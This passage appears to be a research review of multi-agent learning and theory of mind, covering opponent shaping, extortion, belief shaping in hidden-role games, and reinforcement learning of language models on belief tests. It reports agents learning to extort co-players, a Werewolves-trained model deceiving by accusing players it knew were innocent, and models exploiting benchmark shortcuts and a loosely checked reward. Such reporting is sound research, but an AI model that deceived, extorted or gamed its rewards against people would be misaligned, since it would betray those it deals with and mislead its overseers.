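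These agents could read the numbers that made up each other's policies, which no animal can do. In a grid game, Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the co-player's policy from its behaviour. An agent got 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with direct access to each other's policies chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time, compared with only about 60 percent for those that had to estimate the policies.

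A more basic flaw is that LOLA assumes a naive co-player. When two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about how the other learns. Each expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour.

Later methods avoid this assumption. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to determine how an agent's policy changes after each match. The network receives only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in the match. They trained it to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches against naive learners, fixed strategies and copies of itself, and later also against opponents trained to exploit it. In a tournament that included methods with access to the co-player's policy, the method had the highest average score across all the games. It also cooperated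 with copies of itself, but this is less informative because both copies received the average of their rewards during training, which directly encourages cooperation.

### Extortion

An agent that can influence a learner doesn't have to share the benefits fairly. It can use extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, to make cooperation just worthwhile for the co-player and keep most of the gain. Suppose Mia never cooperates after Jon has defected ($a = 0$), and Jon always cooperates:

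| How often Mia returns Jon's cooperation | Mia's payoff | Jon's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **100% (tit-for-tat)** | 1 | 1 |
| **80%** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **60%** | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| **40%** | 1.6 | −0.2 |

If Jon always defected, both would get 0. He should therefore cooperate in the first three cases, even though at 60 percent Mia gets seven times as much as he does. At 40 percent, he would get less than 0 by cooperating, so he will learn to defect.

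Extortion only works on a co-player that adapts, because a player who always defects cannot learn that cooperation would be better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents trained with a method called M-FOS to influence others rediscovered extortion on their own.

Two extortioners with fixed strategies can get stuck in mutual defection, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' tournament, but extortioners that learn can escape it. Suppose Mia and Jon both cooperate after 60 percent of the other's cooperative moves and never after a defection. If they start by defecting, both get 0. Now Mia starts cooperating 10 percentage points more often, both after cooperation and after defection. On average, she gets 0.03 points per round and Jon gets 0.22. If Jon makes the same change, both get 0.25. Each gains by cooperating more because the other reciprocates strongly enough. If they continue until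 they cooperate after 40 percent of defections and after every cooperative move, they eventually always cooperate and get 1 point each per round.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) shows that agents can learn to cooperate by inferring and influencing how their partners learn. Its learning-aware agents play a series of short games with the same co-player and try to maximise their total reward over the series. Naive co-players update their policies between games, so a learning-aware agent can benefit later from what it teaches them early on.

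These agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they themselves started out always defecting. In a version with 20 games of ten rounds each, they led the naive learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end. When two agents that had learned to extort faced each other, both became cooperative.

Cooperation also emerged when naive and learning-aware agents trained together, but not when all the agents were learning-aware. Without naive learners, an agent had no chance to observe that its behaviour could change how others played. In the mixed group, the naive learners gave learning-aware agents a reason to influence others, which drew them away from constant defection. Playing against each other pushed the learning-aware agents from extortion towards cooperation.

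Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why LOLA works. Two LOLA agents cooperated if they imagined the co-player taking only a few learning steps, but earned little if they imagined 20. The imagined learner starts from the co-player's actual policy, so after a few steps it still resembles the real co-player, which is itself trying to extort. After many steps it is much easier to exploit than the real one, so both agents demand too much. LOLA therefore leads to cooperation only if the imagined learner is similar enough to the real co-player.

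In a more complex game, two agents pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. Even so, the naive learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, partly because the players zapped each other less and had more apples to pick. When two learning-aware agents met, they divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by the other methods did.

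### Learning about a partner within one game

In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the researchers still decide which agents are naive learners and which learn to influence them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) found that a single agent can play both roles if it has memory and trains with co-players that are varied enough.

Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the payoffs above. Each agent is a network that remembers the moves and rewards so far. Training changes its weights between games but not during them, so within a game the agent can adapt to its co-player only through the activity in its memory. The agent therefore learns quickly within each game and slowly across many games.

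In half of its training games, an agent plays with another learning agent. In the other half, it plays with a fixed strategy defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers never tell the agent which kind of co-player it has, so it has to infer this from the moves.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent learns to increase its own reward. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choice slightly towards the action that earned more in simulation. Neither method rewards an agent for its co-player's success, whereas the Bayesian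 Reciprocator values the success of partners it believes to be of its own type.

With both methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to recognise how its co-player responded and to choose the best response. That response varies because only a minority of strategies reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. If a strategy reacted only to the agent's last move, as Mia's does, and its two probabilities were random, cooperation would be the best response in only one case in eight. As in the theorem on novelty, the agent can't rely on a single habit when its situation keeps changing.

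The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by extorting it. With predictive policy improvement, the new agent earned about 0.9 points per round, which is less than constant mutual cooperation would have earned it but more than its opponent got. With A2C, it earned about 1.25. However, the A2C agent behaved irregularly, which suggests it had found a weakness in that particular opponent rather than a general way to extort.

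Finally, two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other. Each made cooperation worthwhile for the other, so both cooperated more as a game went on. Training reinforced this change, and they also became more cooperative from one game to the next. Pairs trained with predictive policy improvement reached stable cooperation. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection.

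In the main experiment, all of this can happen at once. The fixed strategies force an agent to keep adapting within each game, which leaves it open to influence from other learning agents. To test whether this adaptation was necessary, Weis and colleagues changed the training in two ways, and repeated each version with ten random seeds, meaning different random starting points:

| Training | Result |
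|---|---|
| **Learning agents and random fixed strategies, not identified** | Cooperation |
| **The same co-players, but identified at the start of each game** | Mutual defection |
| **Only another learning agent** | Mutual defection |

Agents did worse when they had more information about their co-player. If the co-player was a fixed strategy, the agent received all of the strategy's probabilities, and if it was another learning agent, the agent received a marker indicating this. The agent could then learn one policy for fixed strategies and another for learning agents. It no longer had to work out during the game how a learning co-player would respond, so the co-player had little opportunity to influence it.

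These two changes show that the agents' uncertainty about their co-players matters, but a simpler explanation than extortion would also fit. Some of the random strategies reward cooperation, so an agent that doesn't know who it is playing with has a reason to try cooperating with everyone. Two learning agents might begin to cooperate this way without trying to extort each other, and telling them who their co-players are would prevent this too. The staged experiments make the extortion explanation more plausible, but they show only that agents can come to cooperate through extortion. The main experiment provides more direct evidence. Before the agents had settled on cooperation, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it.

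Weis and colleagues also prove that training with predictive policy improvement has possible resting points, where no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games it generates. The proof does not show that agents cooperate at these points, so the only evidence for cooperation is experimental.

### Influencing what others believe

The agents above influence what a co-player does. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a method for influencing what other players believe, and tests it in games with hidden roles. One of these is Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three other players without being identified.

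The agent estimates the probability that each observer assigns to each role the agent might have. After each of its actions, it updates these estimates with Bayes' rule, using the probability that a player in each role would act that way. The update also requires an assumption about what the observer thinks the agent can see. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is a spy. A spy would approve the proposed team for a mission with a probability of 80 percent, and a loyal player with a probability of 40 percent. The observer's suspicion should then rise to 67 percent if the agent approves the team and fall to 25 percent if it votes against the team.

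A separate network learns how valuable each combination of beliefs is to the agent, based on the rewards that follow. Training then favours actions that should lead to valuable beliefs one or more steps later. The calculation has the same form as LOLA's, but the agent considers how it will change the observers' beliefs instead of the weights of their networks. This usually involves far fewer numbers, since a single number can represent a belief about two roles. The researchers don't program the agent to deceive or to be honest, so it tries to hide or reveal its role depending on which leads to more reward.

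Sane and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an earlier method that rewards an agent at every step for disguising its role. The results are averages over a few training runs, three of them for Avalon and the coin game:

| Method | Avalon: games won | Rescue-the-General: games won | Coin game: points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 34.3% | 10.1% | −4.96 |
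| **Reward for disguise** | 24.3% | 4.7% | −5.31 |
| **Belief shaping, one step** | 36.3% | 18.5% | −5.00 |
| **Belief shaping, three steps** | 42.3% | 20.5% | −5.01 |
| **Belief shaping, five steps** | 41.3% | 6.6% | −4.23 |

Rescue-the-General is a visually complex game in which the agent tries to kill a general before others can rescue him. In the coin game, the agent's role changes every episode and it can signal only through its movements. The best version of belief shaping outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games, but its results in Rescue-the-General and the coin game varied so much between runs that the differences there may be due to chance.

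The clearest gain came from better perspective taking. In the versions shown in the table, the agent assumed that everyone shared its view of the game. Sane and colleagues also trained a version for Avalon that estimated each observer's view separately. It won 55.7 percent of games when it planned one step ahead and 50.7 percent when it planned three, so knowing what each observer could see seems to have mattered more than planning further ahead. The agents rewarded for disguise performed poorly, which fits Alon and colleagues' buyer and seller, where deception is worthwhile only in some situations.

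It is less certain that the agent changed what the observers believed. The calculation uses the agent's own estimates of their beliefs, and the observers might not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule or represent any beliefs at all. The agent also trained with its opponents, so it may have learned how these particular opponents react. In Avalon it was always a spy, and its victories show how useful the method is for misleading opponents. The spies also have to coordinate with each other, but the win rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better cooperation.

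### The limits of these results

The prisoner's dilemma in Weis and colleagues' experiment has two players, two actions and the same payoffs in every round. Both players see every move. Real partners often have different information, and it can be hard to tell whether someone has cooperated. The apple game of Meulemans and colleagues is more complex, but its agents trained with a method that distinguishes naive learners from the others, so the results don't show that Weis and colleagues' simpler training would work there.

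The agents also don't have to attribute beliefs to anyone. They need to learn how a co-player's strategy responds to cooperation and defection. Nobody holds a false belief about where something is or what has happened, so the game cannot test whether an agent would understand one. An agent might succeed with a behaviour rule such as "cooperate a few times, then continue only if the co-player cooperates more in return". An agent following this rule would adapt to many co-players but could be extorted.

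Weis and colleagues' agents learned best responses, so they have an incentive to exploit a player who always cooperates. Their cooperation depends on their partner reciprocating. The learning agents that cooperated had also trained together, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a capable learner from a different training run, which might reciprocate too weakly or demand too much.

### Comparison with learning and natural selection

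Learning at two speeds has a parallel in animals. Within a game, an agent adapts to its co-player, like an animal learning during its lifetime. Between games, training changes how the agent adapts, somewhat as natural selection changes how a species learns. Both training and natural selection favour ways of learning that have led to high rewards. The training used by Lee and colleagues is an even closer parallel because it chooses a learning rule according to the rewards that an agent collects over a long series of matches.

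Simply learning to increase one's own payoff can also be a poor strategy in evolutionary models. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022), selection acted on the learning rules themselves, and such selfish learning was unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026), learners' tendency to switch reliably to whatever seemed better often increased without limit under selection, but in some situations it settled at a finite value, so learning remained noisy.

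But training changes a single network to increase its own reward, whereas selection can favour a type that lowers everyone's payoff, as in the traveller's dilemma. Training also adjusts the network's weights according to what happened in the agent's own games. An animal's genes don't pass on what it has learned, so selection can build on successful learning only indirectly, through the survival and reproduction of animals that learned well.

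In an evolving population, the variety of partners would also have a different source. Weis and colleagues made sure that half of an agent's training games were against random fixed strategies, however badly these strategies did. In an evolving population, many of them would die out because better players exploited them. Unless mutation or migration kept replacing them, the learners would play mainly with each other, and agents that trained only with each other ended up defecting. An established population of cooperative learners might not break down immediately, but selection for the ability to adapt to unfamiliar partners would weaken.

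The rewards in Weis and colleagues' experiment are fixed, but selection can also change what an animal finds rewarding. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) modelled animals that learn by reinforcement how to compete for food. Selection readily biased how much the animals valued different actions, and often split the population into individuals that learned differently. Evolution could therefore produce cooperation by making it rewarding in itself, without animals having to influence how their partners learn.

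## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, so whatever they knew about co-players came from playing. Developers first train language models to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. This text contains many explanations of what people want, know and wrongly believe, including many retellings of the Sally–Anne test. Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after a stage in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. If the finished model passes a test of theory of mind, the result doesn't show which stage produced the ability.

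Researchers have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out what it contributes. Most of the studies below start with models that already follow instructions, rather than models fresh from pretraining, so they measure only what further training adds. They also use fairly small models, whose scores are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### Predicting a co-player and playing well

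Researchers can ask a language model to predict its co-player's next move, then check whether the model's own move makes sense given that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict a co-player "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt rationally to them "functional theory of mind". They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind.

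Suppose a co-player takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ rounds, and the model predicts $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T$. The literal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\, \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big),$$

where $\phi$ translates actions into whatever the test is about, such as goals or beliefs, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far apart the two results are. In the paper's experiments, $\phi$ leaves the actions as they are and $\mathbb{D}$ is the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional regret is

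$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the model gets in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ the reward it would get with the best policy against this co-player.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win might be worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If a co-player plays rock 100 times, always playing paper earns 100 points. A model that chooses all three moves equally often averages 0, so its regret is 100, or 1 per round, even if it correctly predicts rock every time.

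Several language models came close to this. Riemer and colleagues had them play 100 rounds against a co-player that always made the same move, and compared them with a small reinforcement learner that only kept a table of values:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLAMA-2 70B** | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
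| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B** | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| **Table learner** | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Even when told what its co-player was about to do, LLAMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round, three times that of the table learner.

The DeepSeek model, by contrast, generally played well but predicted badly. It had learned to reason in writing before answering by training on the output of another model, which was trained by reinforcement learning. It did not play well in every case. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma against a co-player similar to tit-for-tat, it predicted 89 percent of moves correctly but scored 4.8 points per round less than the best policy, while the table learner scored 0.25 less.

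These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The gap has also appeared in newer models, for example on the household tasks that Juneja and colleagues published in 2026.

A model can do well on either measure without attributing mental states to anyone, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge. To predict another rock after fifty rocks, it only has to continue a pattern, which is what pretraining teaches. The LLAMA-2 models with little training beyond pretraining did in fact predict better than the versions trained to hold conversations, but mostly played worse. Low regret isn't evidence of theory of mind either, because the table learner achieved it by tracking which moves were rewarded.

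### Reasoning or shortcuts

Early results from reinforcement learning on questions about beliefs looked strong. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions about stories in which characters move objects and leave rooms. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, with another point at stake for following the required format. The training questions covered beliefs only up to the third order, but on fourth-order questions the smallest model's accuracy rose from 24 to 86 percent and the best model's from 18 to 94.5 percent.

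However, the smaller models nearly stopped writing out their reasoning. One model's responses became 88 percent shorter, while its accuracy on one set of stories rose from 41 to 79 percent. Models trained only to imitate correct answers, without reasoning or reinforcement learning, did about as well. Lu and colleagues concluded that models might solve these tests without working out what anyone believes.

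Sarangi and Salam (2025) found stronger signs of this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on various combinations of three question sets. Its scores rose sharply on those sets but stayed between 57 and 62 percent on a fourth, OpenToM, where it had scored 59 percent before training. One model learned to answer more than 90 percent of one kind of question about a set of conversations correctly, but it got no better at listing which characters knew a given fact from those conversations.

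The most suspicious result came from a set called Hi-ToM. After training on first-order to third-order questions, the model did better the more deeply nested the beliefs were:

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| **After training** | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason. Many Hi-ToM questions can be answered with a shortcut, which is to give the object's location when the first person named in the question left. Suppose Ann and Ben see a ball in a box, and the question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks it is. The shortcut works if Ann leaves first, because she knows nothing about later moves. It fails if Ben leaves first and Ann sees somebody move the ball before leaving herself, because she knows Ben missed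 the move. Still, the shortcut gives the right answer to 95 percent of all Hi-ToM questions and 99 percent of third- and fourth-order ones.

The team found shortcuts in four of the eight sets of questions they examined, including all the sets on which the two earlier studies had trained their models. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM, where they found none, and also tested it on two other sets:

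| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| **Imitating correct answers** | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| **Reinforcement learning with written reasoning** | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 78.7 percent on OpenToM. When the researchers changed a few words to reverse the correct answer, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning and by 17 points for the model trained to imitate answers.

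Good training data therefore helps, but the model still improved mostly on the kind of question it had practised. It gained 43 points on those questions and only 3 on ToMATO. It gained 9 on ExploreToM, but that is one of the sets with shortcuts.

The same problem affects a more recent method. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to write a short rule before answering. The rule is meant to help models that understand what somebody believes but fail to predict what that person will do. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a colleague secretly replaces it with almond milk. A suitable rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

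Models trained to write rules averaged 74 percent over four sets of questions, compared with 67 percent for models trained to reason freely. Most of this advantage came from Hi-ToM and ToMi, two of the sets in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. The reward checked only that the answer was correct and that the rule contained the word "if" followed by some text, so a model that answered correctly could get the full reward even if its rule was useless. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to another language model, rules from the smallest models made its answers worse, while rules from larger models usually improved them.

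### What rewards can add to pretraining

Most of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes the answer more or less likely depending on its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

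A model must therefore find a correct answer by itself before training can reinforce it, so reinforcement learning depends heavily on the abilities the model gained in earlier training. If the model is right 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 8 percent of the time. If it is right 30 percent of the time, this rises to 94 percent.

Some results suggest that the untrained models already had part of the ability. In Oh and colleagues' study, asking them to write a rule raised their average accuracy by about 7 points. Zhong and colleagues gave an untrained model the reasoning that a trained one had written, without the final answer, and its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46 to 75 percent. The untrained model could evidently follow much of this reasoning, although it had not produced it. But the reasoning may have made the answer obvious, so this doesn't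 show that the model already had the whole ability. A more direct test would give the untrained model a very large number of attempts at each question and check whether the trained model solves any questions that the untrained one never does.

### Learning from wins and losses

Players in a game react to a model's answers, unlike characters in a story. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on games with hidden roles. In Werewolves, two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and four villagers try to identify them and vote them out during the day. One villager, the Seer, can check one player each night. Apart from a penalty for invalid actions, the reward depended only on which side won.

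The main model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated turns from games that other, mostly stronger models had won. It then learned by reinforcement while playing one seat, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, as the opposing team. He and colleagues tested it on the three games it had practised and on three new ones:

| Win rate against Gemma | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | After 240 steps |
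|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Practised games** | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| **New games** | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |

This study separates the effects of the two stages of training unusually well. Imitation helped only in the practised games. Reinforcement learning also helped in new ones, but further training undid much of that gain. However, the researchers chose the version trained for 180 steps because it did best in the new games. In a second run, the win rate in new games reached 51 percent after 60 steps but had fallen back to 38 percent by step 180. Ten runs with a lighter form of training averaged 46 percent, so some improvement seems real.

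The researchers also tested the model against an unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. When the model had to find the hidden players, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 41 to 57 percent. When it was hiding, its win rate stayed at 37.5 percent, although it had risen from 52 to 74 percent against Gemma. Its deception seems to have exploited weaknesses of the opponent it had trained with. The deception also became harder to disprove, because hidden players stated fewer known falsehoods and more often accused someone they knew to be innocent, which other players could not check against the record of the game.

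The villagers' success may have required little reasoning about beliefs. After training, the Seer more often revealed what it had found, and the villagers more often voted together. In 37 of 60 games of Werewolves, they all voted for the same werewolf on the first day, compared with 15 before reinforcement learning. They may have learned to follow a teammate who claims to know the answer, which is a good policy but different from working out who is lying.

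This could explain why Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They found that training on wins and losses alone did not reliably teach models to deduce hidden roles, and that models improved when the training also included signals about how well they read and influenced other players.

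### Opponent models in poker

Language models can also learn about their opponents during a game without any change to their weights. The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained adapt within a game too, but a language model can also draw on what it learned from text. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100 hands of poker per session. They varied whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, and ran five sessions for each of the four combinations.

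Agents with notes soon described their opponents as aggressive or cautious. Later they predicted what an opponent's bet meant in particular situations, and sometimes considered what the opponent thought of them. Language models graded these descriptions from level 0 to level 5. Every session without notes scored 0, even when the agents had received advice on strategy. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour.

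The contrast may be partly due to the method. The graders assessed the agents' notes, and agents without memory were not allowed to write any, so the grades could leave out whatever those agents thought about their opponents during a hand.

The notes were also not very accurate. Only 31 of 56 descriptions of an opponent were right about the direction in which that opponent differed from the others, which is hardly better than chance. Agents changed their play more after describing an opponent than agents without notes did at arbitrary points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could not show whether the notes were an advantage, because in each session either all the players had them or none did. Lin and Hou write that the behaviour can emerge "from interaction dynamics alone", but Claude had learned from human text before it played, and the experiment didn't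 vary that training.

### Learning to predict a partner's thoughts

A reward measures how well a model did and doesn't show what its partner was thinking. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) instead used the partner's thoughts as the training signal. Their method, ToM2Vec, is a useful comparison but isn't reinforcement learning, because it never rewards the model for playing well.

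During training, two copies of the model Qwen3-8B play together. One of them, the partner, writes out its reasoning, and the software records its network's internal activity at ten points in the text. The other copy cannot see this reasoning and has to produce ten similar patterns of activity from what it knows about the game. If $z_k$ is the partner's pattern at point $k$ and $\hat z_k$ the prediction, training reduces

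$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k).$$

The cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction gives a loss of 0. In later games, the agent first produces its ten patterns, then reasons and acts with them as additional input.

Sivakumaran and colleagues measured both how well agents played and how well they answered questions about their partner in the cooking game Overcooked. Each question had six possible answers. They also trained a version that had to predict the partner's thoughts in words:

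| | Untrained | Predicting thoughts in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked score** | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| **Successful negotiations** | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| **Hanabi score (maximum 25)** | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| **What the partner thinks the agent is trying to do** | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| **What the partner wants to do** | 53.0% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| **What the partner will do next** | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

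An agent that received its partner's actual thoughts scored 117.7 in Overcooked, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible improvement. The trained agent also outscored the untrained one with partners it had never met, by an average of 17 points with GPT-5.4 and 8 with Gemma-4. The Hanabi score is still far below the 24 points or more that specialised reinforcement learning agents achieve.

Literal and functional theory of mind improved together here, unlike in the rock-paper-scissors experiments. It is less clear that the ten patterns represent a partner's mind. The training partner is a copy of the agent, so the agent may partly be predicting what it would think itself, much as Raileanu and colleagues' agents used their own policy as a model of other players. In Overcooked, both players know the current state of the kitchen, which leaves little room for false beliefs. However, Sivakumaran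 and colleagues report better results on false-belief tests like Sally–Anne.

### Predicting how real people respond

The co-players in these experiments are almost all programs, but many uses of language models depend on how people react. For example, an assistant that negotiates for somebody has to choose between making a concession and repeating its offer with a justification. To compare the two, it needs a model that predicts how the other person will respond to each. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) calls this a social world model.

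Jiang and Wang examined 113 works for direct tests of such predictions, meaning experiments in which the researchers or the system chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared the response with a forecast. Only two works did this in their main evaluation. One predicted what learners in an educational game would do after a randomly chosen activity, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail. None of the 25 works on language models included such an experiment. Jiang and Wang found both studies only in a later, targeted search, so they may have missed others, and a lack of tests doesn't show that the ability is absent.

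Records of past conversations are a poor substitute, because people choose their moves for a reason. Suppose that friendly negotiators accept 80 percent of offers and hostile ones 20 percent, whether or not they receive a concession, but that people mostly make concessions to friendly negotiators:

| Offers accepted | With a concession | Without a concession |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly negotiators** | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
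| **Hostile negotiators** | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| **Total** | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

A model given only the totals would predict the records fairly well but incorrectly estimate that concessions more than double the chance of agreement.

Jiang and Wang therefore propose an experiment that picks one of the two messages at random. Before the pick, the model forecasts the probability $\hat p$ that the person will accept after each message. Its error is $(\hat p - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if not. A forecast of 70 percent would have an error of 0.09 after an acceptance and 0.49 after a refusal. To pass, the model must have smaller errors than both a forecast that uses only the conversation so far and one that uses only the average success of each message. This requires some information about how this particular person will respond to this particular message.

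Even a model that passed such tests might not choose its actions well. In the study of the educational game, a model that predicted learners' responses better led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.
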